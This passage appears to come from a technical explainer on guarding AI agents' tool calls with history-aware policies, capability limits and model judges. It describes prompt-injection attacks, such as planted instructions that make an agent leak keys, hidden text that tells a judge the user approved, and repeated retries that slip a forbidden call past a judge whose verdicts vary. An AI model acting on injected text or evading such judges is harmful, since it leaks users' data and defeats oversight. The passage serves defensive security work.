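If the rule's author writes `request` instead of `response`, the rule blocks every transfer, including the first, because each request matches itself. AWS warns about this in its guide.

The mistake is easy to make because `request` is the right choice in a spending cap, where `response` lets parallel transfers through. A cool-down that correctly uses `response` also lets parallel transfers through. A more robust version would count the requests in the last minute, including the current one, and deny the transfer if there is more than one, so that a request doesn't block itself.

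Other mistakes come from comparing the wrong fields. Another example in the same guide permits a balance lookup for a customer only after two transfers to that customer's account. The rule compares the transfer's destination account with the lookup's customer ID. But the lookup tool returns the customer ID and the account ID as separate fields, so the two values may well differ. If they do, the count of matching transfers stays at zero and the engine denies every lookup. Both fields contain text, so a type check wouldn't catch the mistake.

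A rule that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too strict. In the PCAS policy for the airline, every change to a reservation requires the customer's explicit confirmation. The rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the relevant conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer who says yes to a seat change has also satisfied the rule for a later cancellation. Palumbo and colleagues document this behaviour, but someone who left out the connection by accident would see no sign of it in ordinary use, because the looser rule never blocks a legitimate call.

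### Whether models can write the policies

One reply to these difficulties is that people needn't write the rules themselves. AWS lets administrators describe a temporal policy in plain language instead of writing it in Dogwood. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate written requirements into Agent-C's language. Sapien goes furthest, because a model writes a new policy for each task and nobody reviews it. Agents using Sapien completed almost as many tasks as agents without a policy, which is good evidence that current models can produce workable rules.

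Some policies failed, mainly because the model made wrong assumptions about details missing from its input. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked to update a "standing order" for rent, which the bank's records listed as a one-time payment. The policy used a language model to check whether the payment was a standing order, and the check returned "no". Other policies left out a tool that the agent needed to read some data, or were written for a different data format. Tiffany and colleagues add that a task can also fail when a broken tool requires a workaround that the policy's author didn't foresee.

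Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, as Tiffany and colleagues expect, but they can't remove the cause. The separation that protects the policy-writing model from planted instructions also withholds the bank's description of the payment from it. An administrator could supply more trusted information, such as sample records or a list of permitted values, but someone would have to prepare it and keep hostile text out.

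A wrong guess matters more when the agent has no other way to do the task. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, where blocks were much rarer, agents followed only 17 of 54 blocked calls with an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 runs with a block failed. Most of those blocks stopped the action the user had asked for, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to do it.

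Models also write rules that are too loose. On Toolathlon, 16% of the attacks that Sapien left open succeeded because the policy could have been tighter. These policies often named only the folder or code repository that the agent could write to, so an attacker could have changed other files there. In one AgentDojo policy, the model misnamed an argument, which left the real argument unrestricted. A simple check against the tool's documentation would have caught the error.

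Some systems limit the errors a model can make when it translates instructions into rules. VIGIL lets the model use only actions and argument names that occur in the run, and it reports any instruction the model can't express with them. It also gives the model a structured format for the translation. When Li and colleagues removed that format, the model more often banned an action outright where the instructions required steps in a certain order, and the share of violations found fell from 96% to 90%.

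Palumbo and colleagues also use a model to translate written rulebooks, but they fix the policy before the agent starts work and treat the translation as unproven. They propose checking that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. These checks catch missing or invented rules more easily than slightly wrong ones. For example, a cool-down rule that uses `request` would pass both checks.

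Whoever reviews a generated rule still needs to know how the language treats the current request, parallel calls and failed actions. Someone who doesn't know this can judge a list of short call sequences with expected verdicts more easily than the code. AWS's guide gives such lists for its examples. The list for the cool-down rule has three entries: a first transfer, another within a minute, and another after the minute. A rule that wrongly uses `request` fails on the first entry. The rule that uses `response` passes all three, but it also allows two transfers sent at the same moment, which would take a fourth entry to catch.

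## Alternatives: fewer capabilities per session, and model judges

Much of the work in a history-aware policy is recording what the agent has done and writing rules about it. An administrator can try to avoid both by limiting each session to tools that can't be combined to cause the harm. Another option is to keep the same tools and have a language model read the conversation and judge each tool call.

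The proof shows that per-call rules can exclude a sequence only by forbidding one of its calls. Forbidding a call in every session may make the agent useless, but an agent doesn't need the same tools in every session, so the first option is to forbid the call only in some of them. If the agent can't post in any session where it can read configuration files, it can't read the key and then post it, and the policy engine doesn't need to track earlier calls.

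Combinations of tools do seem to cause many of the problems. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, cite a security test of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. (Chris Schneider of Microsoft is not the Schneider who studied what monitors can enforce.)

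### Three capabilities that should not meet

The best-known version of this idea comes from the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

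An attacker who wants to steal data by prompt injection needs all three: untrusted content to bring the instructions in, private data to steal, and an outbound channel to send it out. If any one is missing, the theft fails, even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions. The best argument for the rule is that it prevents the theft without anyone having to detect the attack or rely on the model to resist it.

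Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a rule that an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In Meta's wording, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the third property covers changing state as well as communicating externally. The rule therefore also applies to an agent that an attacker could trick into deleting records, whereas Willison was concerned with stolen data.

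In September 2026, AWS security staff and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, similarly advised against letting any single component hold all three capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They don't treat this as sufficient, and also recommend a policy engine that checks each tool call and denies it by default, and automatic suspension of any agent that crosses a set threshold.

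A program can check the three-capability rule by looking up an agent's tools in a table. Bernstein, an open-source program that coordinates coding agents, does this for every agent it runs and rejects tools that aren't in the table. Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model* describes an attack much like example A, in which an agent reads a secret, takes in an attacker's text from a bug report and posts the secret to an outside address.

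In the sample output of Bernstein's *capability matrix*, an agent needs only two tools, `web_fetch` and `read_file`, to have all three capabilities. `web_fetch`, which loads web pages, counts as both untrusted content and external communication, presumably because a page may contain an attacker's text and a web address can carry data out.

The check can give the wrong result if the table misclassifies a tool. The same output lists a tool named `gh.issue_comment` as having access to private data and communicating externally, but not as a source of untrusted content. Strangers can comment on a public GitHub project, so the tool is also a source of untrusted content if it can read comments as well as post them. In that case, an agent with this tool and `read_file` would pass the check despite having all three capabilities.

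Some useful agents need all three capabilities. Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new messages from all kinds of senders, searches older mail for context and sends replies. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, Meta allows such an agent to run under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. For Email-Bot, this could mean that someone has to approve every reply, and people tire of doing that.

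An administrator could instead split the work between two agents. One reads strangers' messages, and the other has access to the older mail and writes the replies. But the second agent has to know what the strangers asked, and that information may contain the attacker's instructions. The split works only if something, such as data labels, restricts what passes between the two agents.

### Merging the policies of all the tools

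Schneider and colleagues describe each tool in more detail than three yes-or-no properties. Their system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), requires a policy for every tool that gives the highest sensitivity of the data it handles, on a scale from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. The policy also specifies whether the data must stay inside the organisation, whether the tool sends data out, which network zones the tool may run in and how long a session may last. Finally, it sets each control in a list from a US government catalogue of standard security controls to allow, restrict or deny.

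The first phase runs before the session starts. DSCC takes the tools that the session needs and merges their policies by choosing the strictest value of each field. Let $C_i$ be the sensitivity level of tool $i$, $\phi_i$ its ban on sending data out (1 if there is one, 0 if not), $Z_i$ its permitted zones and $\tau_i$ its maximum session length. The session then gets

$$C = \max_i C_i, \qquad \phi = \max_i \phi_i, \qquad Z = \bigcap_i Z_i, \qquad \tau = \min_i \tau_i.$$

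DSCC rejects the session if the merged policy contradicts itself. In example A, the file reader is Confidential and the chat tool sends data out. Together they make a Confidential session with an outbound tool, which DSCC never allows, so the agent can't start a session with both tools.

Adding a tool can make the merged policy stricter but never looser. Checking the tools only in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but there is no zone where all three may run.

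DSCC's default mode, clearance mode, requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, so tools at different levels can't work together. Its other mode, taint mode, drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from outbound tools.

Schneider and colleagues ran the first phase on every combination of 16 policies, which cover 32 tools. They modelled 22 of the tools on those of a real coding agent.

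| Combination | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| two policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| three tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These are shares of possible combinations, not of attacks or of tasks someone wanted done, and the test involved no agents. Schneider and colleagues point out that the rates depend on how the policies are spread over the four levels, so another organisation's tools would give different numbers.

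In this catalogue, for example, reading files is Confidential, running shell commands is Restricted, keeping a to-do list is Internal and searching the web is Public. In clearance mode, a coding agent could have only one of these four tools in a session. In taint mode, it could have the first three, but it couldn't look up documentation on the web in the same session in which it reads the code. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy in both modes.

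Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness on the grounds that an organisation can notice a wrongly blocked session and correct the policy, but can't take back a leak. DSCC reports which tool's policy caused the rejection, so the organisation knows where to start. Schneider and colleagues also suggest splitting long workflows into shorter sessions with fewer tools each.

The second phase does use memory. While the agent works, DSCC records the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched and whether any of that data must stay inside the organisation. If an outbound call would break the policy given this record, DSCC blocks the call and ends the session. This is similar to the two-state rule for example A, but with more levels, and it blocks harmless posts for the same reason.

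Schneider and colleagues illustrate the second phase with three scenarios. In one, an agent reads public documents, queries salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and DSCC ends the session. But under the catalogue's classifications, the first phase would have rejected this session at the start because it combines a Confidential database tool with an outbound tool. It would also have rejected the other two, including a harmless one in which an agent posts a summary of public data to Slack. The second phase therefore seems to add protection mainly when a tool reads something more sensitive than its policy declares.

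### Weighing combinations instead of banning them

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents CAPSPLIT-IB, a system designed to avoid such broad bans. It represents dangerous combinations as weighted hyperedges, which are graph edges that can link more than two points. A single hyperedge can therefore join untrusted content, private data and an outbound tool.

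The paper also introduces a benchmark, CCL-Bench, which turns existing security tests into matched variants to estimate how much of the risk comes from combining capabilities. In a hypothetical example, attacks succeed in 2% of runs when an agent has any one or two of the capabilities and in 30% when it has all three. Almost all the risk then comes from having all three together, so a shield can allow any two.

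When a call is unsafe, CAPSPLIT-IB looks for the smallest change that would make it safe. On tasks from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. The paper also reports that agents were more useful on context-dependent tasks with CAPSPLIT-IB than with defences that track data flow. For an agent like Email-Bot, this is more promising than a flat ban because the agent keeps its tools. But if a call is dangerous only because of what the agent has already read, the shield still needs some memory of what that was.

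### What fewer capabilities do for the three examples

In example A, whether the three-capability rule prevents the leak depends on why the agent posts the key. If an attacker planted instructions in the configuration file, the rule forbids the session, provided that the table lists the file as untrusted content and the team's channel as external. Neither entry is obvious, because the company's own engineers write the file and read the channel. If the agent posts the key by mistake, the rule may not prevent the leak, because an agent with only private data and an outbound channel satisfies the rule and can still post the key.

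DSCC also guards against the mistake, because it keeps Confidential data and outbound tools apart whatever the cause. It doesn't need a record of the agent's calls. However, the agent can no longer read the configuration and report its findings in the same session, so somebody has to post the diagnosis to the channel and make sure the key isn't in it.

Example B needs only one tool, so there is no combination of tools to remove. DSCC treats 500 deletions the same as one, because merging a policy with itself changes nothing ($\max(C, C) = C$). Its limit on session length doesn't help either, since the catalogue's database policy allows 24 hours, far more than a runaway agent needs. Meta's rule forbids the session if the agent also reads untrusted text, which protects against an attacker who orders the deletion but not against a misread date filter.

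In example C, the agent needs the lookup to find the account number and the transfer to make the payment. Restricting its tools therefore can't block a payment to the wrong account while still allowing a payment to the right one.

### A model that reads the conversation

Unlike a list of capabilities or a counter, a language model can take into account why the agent is making a call. In example B, a planned clear-out and a runaway deletion can have the same calls and the same total. A judge that reads the conversation can distinguish them because one user asked for a clear-out and the other only wanted some test entries deleted. The administrator can also write the policy in ordinary language, without learning how Dogwood treats parallel requests.

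PolicyGuard, the system by Kang and colleagues, puts such a judge between a customer service agent and its tools. They call it a verifier, and it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call that would change something, such as cancelling a booking. Calls that only read data skip the check.
2. A language model receives the proposed call, the company's written policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation with its tool results. Another model has written the checklist from the policy in advance.
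3. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met. One version of its instructions tells it to trust only values that a tool result confirms, not the customer's claims.
4. It passes the call, or blocks it and tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing, for example that the customer hasn't yet answered a question about insurance.

Kang and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench four times each and counted a task as passed only if all four runs succeeded. The verifier and the agent always used the same model, so a stronger model couldn't make up for a weaker one's mistakes. They compared the verifier with ToolGuard, whose code receives only the call's arguments.

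| Agent model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse what the customer wants. With PolicyGuard, all three agents succeeded in every run of all 24. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each succeeded in every run of 18 tasks, and Sonnet did so in 23.

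The verifier depends on seeing the dialogue. Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a version of the verifier that had no checklist, then ran the 26 tasks that require a change to the database. The agent completed the task in none of 104 runs, compared with 26% when the verifier could read the dialogue. This is consistent with the formal limit on checkers without history.

A separate verifier also helped more than self-review. GPT-5.4 completed 58% of the tasks with the verifier and 50% when it reviewed its own calls using the same policy and checklist.

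The results outside the airline are much weaker. With PolicyGuard, the agent completed one more of the 114 tasks in the shop and one more of the 114 in a telephone company. In 88 of the telephone tasks the agent should refuse something, and even with the verifier it succeeded in all four runs on only nine of them. A judge that is perfect on one rulebook can be nearly useless on another, so an administrator has to test it on the rules it will enforce.

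*ToolSafe* (2026) presents TS-Guard, a model trained specifically to read the interaction history before each tool call and judge whether the request is harmful and whether the call is connected to an attack.

### Google's and Snowflake's judges

Google Cloud sells a judge of this kind as a managed service called semantic governance policies. Before each tool call, a language model reads the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools and the administrator's plain-English rules. It checks whether the call fits the request and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the service replaces the call with a denial message.

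One of Google's sample rules is "Allow shipping requests only for addresses that have been previously validated." This is a history-aware policy with the same structure as the lookup rule in example C. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* also describes the service as a way to prevent unsafe combinations of tools.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The only rule bars sending unreleased quarterly results to addresses outside the company. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. When hidden text in a document instructs the agent to delete draft forecasts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. No rule about email would have covered that case. These examples are Google's illustrations, not test results.

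The service is still in preview and doesn't check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so if a rule depends on the date of the earnings release, someone has to put that date in the agent's instructions.

Snowflake, a data platform company, has built a detector that examines whole traces rather than single calls. A small model screens every trace and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which also considers the user's role and permissions. The detector raises alerts for security staff to investigate.

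All the published figures come from Snowflake's own trials. In about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's security, the detector first found risky activity by every user, but it raised no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. In about 12,000 traces from engineers, it flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by ordinary development work that resembled a network scan. The detector now processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36 a day.

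Those numbers support Snowflake's claim that context reduces false alarms, but they don't measure how much harm the detector misses. Snowflake had three other models review every trace in the trials and referred disagreements to people, but it doesn't report how many dangerous traces the detector had let through.

### Judges on the three examples

In example A, a judge may detect the key even if the agent has split it up or spelled it backwards, which a search for the exact text can't do. But the key has to be in the judge's input. PolicyGuard truncates any message longer than 1,500 characters in the history that the verifier reads, so a key far down in a long configuration file could be missing. Snowflake removes access keys from traces before its models read them. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the detector has to rely on whatever replaces the key.

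Example B is harder for judges because no single deletion looks wrong, which is why the purpose check in Pandey and colleagues' test made no measurable difference. Google's overview leaves rate limits to other products. It would be better for ordinary code to count the deletions and give the judge the total, so that the model only has to decide whether 50,000 is reasonable for this request.

In example C, a model judge given the tool results can detect that the account number does not match any lookup, but ordinary code can make that comparison exactly and with very little computation. The judge is more useful for the mistake that AWS's rule allows, in which the agent looks up the wrong customer and then pays the account it found.

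### Varying verdicts and hostile text

Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Help Net Security, warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them, and using the service alongside other controls.

Variation matters most when an agent can try again. Suppose a judge denies a certain forbidden call 95% of the time and each attempt is independent. An agent that proposes the call 20 times gets it through with a probability of

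$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The risk is probably lower than this because real verdicts on the same call are not independent. A fixed rule denies the call all 20 times if the relevant history hasn't changed. An engine can limit retries, but it needs a counter to do so.

The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. An email that gets the agent to forward the user's mail can include a second paragraph telling the judge that the user approved this last week. The judge and the agent may also be the same model, as in Kang and colleagues' main test, and so have the same weaknesses.

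Kang and colleagues tried three simple deceptions on the 24 airline tasks that call for a refusal. In two, the customer falsely claimed to have a supervisor's approval or a verified identity. In the third, a planted note in the tool results described the request as pre-approved. With PolicyGuard, the share of tasks in which all four runs succeeded fell from 100% to between 87.5% and 95.8%. Without it, the share was 66.7% to 75%. The verifier helps against crude attempts, but an attacker who could study it and tailor the text to it would be a harder test.

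### Narrow questions inside a fixed rule

Sapien asks a language model yes-or-no questions, which limits the damage if the model is fooled. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of `notes.md`, code enforces that the agent reads the file first and then sends one email, only to Alice. The model decides only whether the email is a faithful summary. It receives only the document and the proposed email, so hostile text elsewhere in the session never reaches it.

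If $F$ is the set of calls that the fixed rule allows at a given moment and $J$ the set that the judge approves, the policy allows

$$F \cap J \subseteq F.$$

An attacker who fools the judge completely makes $J$ include everything, and the agent can still do no more than $F$ allows.

The same formula describes Google's service, since its judge can remove calls but can't override an agent's ordinary permissions. The two systems differ in the size of $F$. An attacker who fools Google's judge can do anything the agent's permissions and other controls allow, which may include access to the whole inbox and every recipient, while an attacker who fools Sapien can get one misleading email sent to Alice.

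The narrow questions add little overhead because there are few of them. In tests by Tiffany and colleagues, policies used an average of 0.6 questions per task on AgentDojo and about one on Toolathlon. On AgentDojo, this added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per task, depending on the model. How much security the questions add is unknown, because the published rates are based on the assumption that an attacker fools all of these judges.

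A judge that can only deny calls loses part of its appeal, because it can't make exceptions for legitimate work. In example B, it can't raise a limit of 1,000 deletions to permit a legitimate clear-out of 50,000 records. The administrator can set the fixed limit at 50,000 and rely on the judge to stop smaller deletions that don't fit the request, but if the judge is fooled, 50,000 records may be lost. Alternatively, the administrator can keep the limit at 1,000 and have a person raise it for the afternoon of the clear-out.
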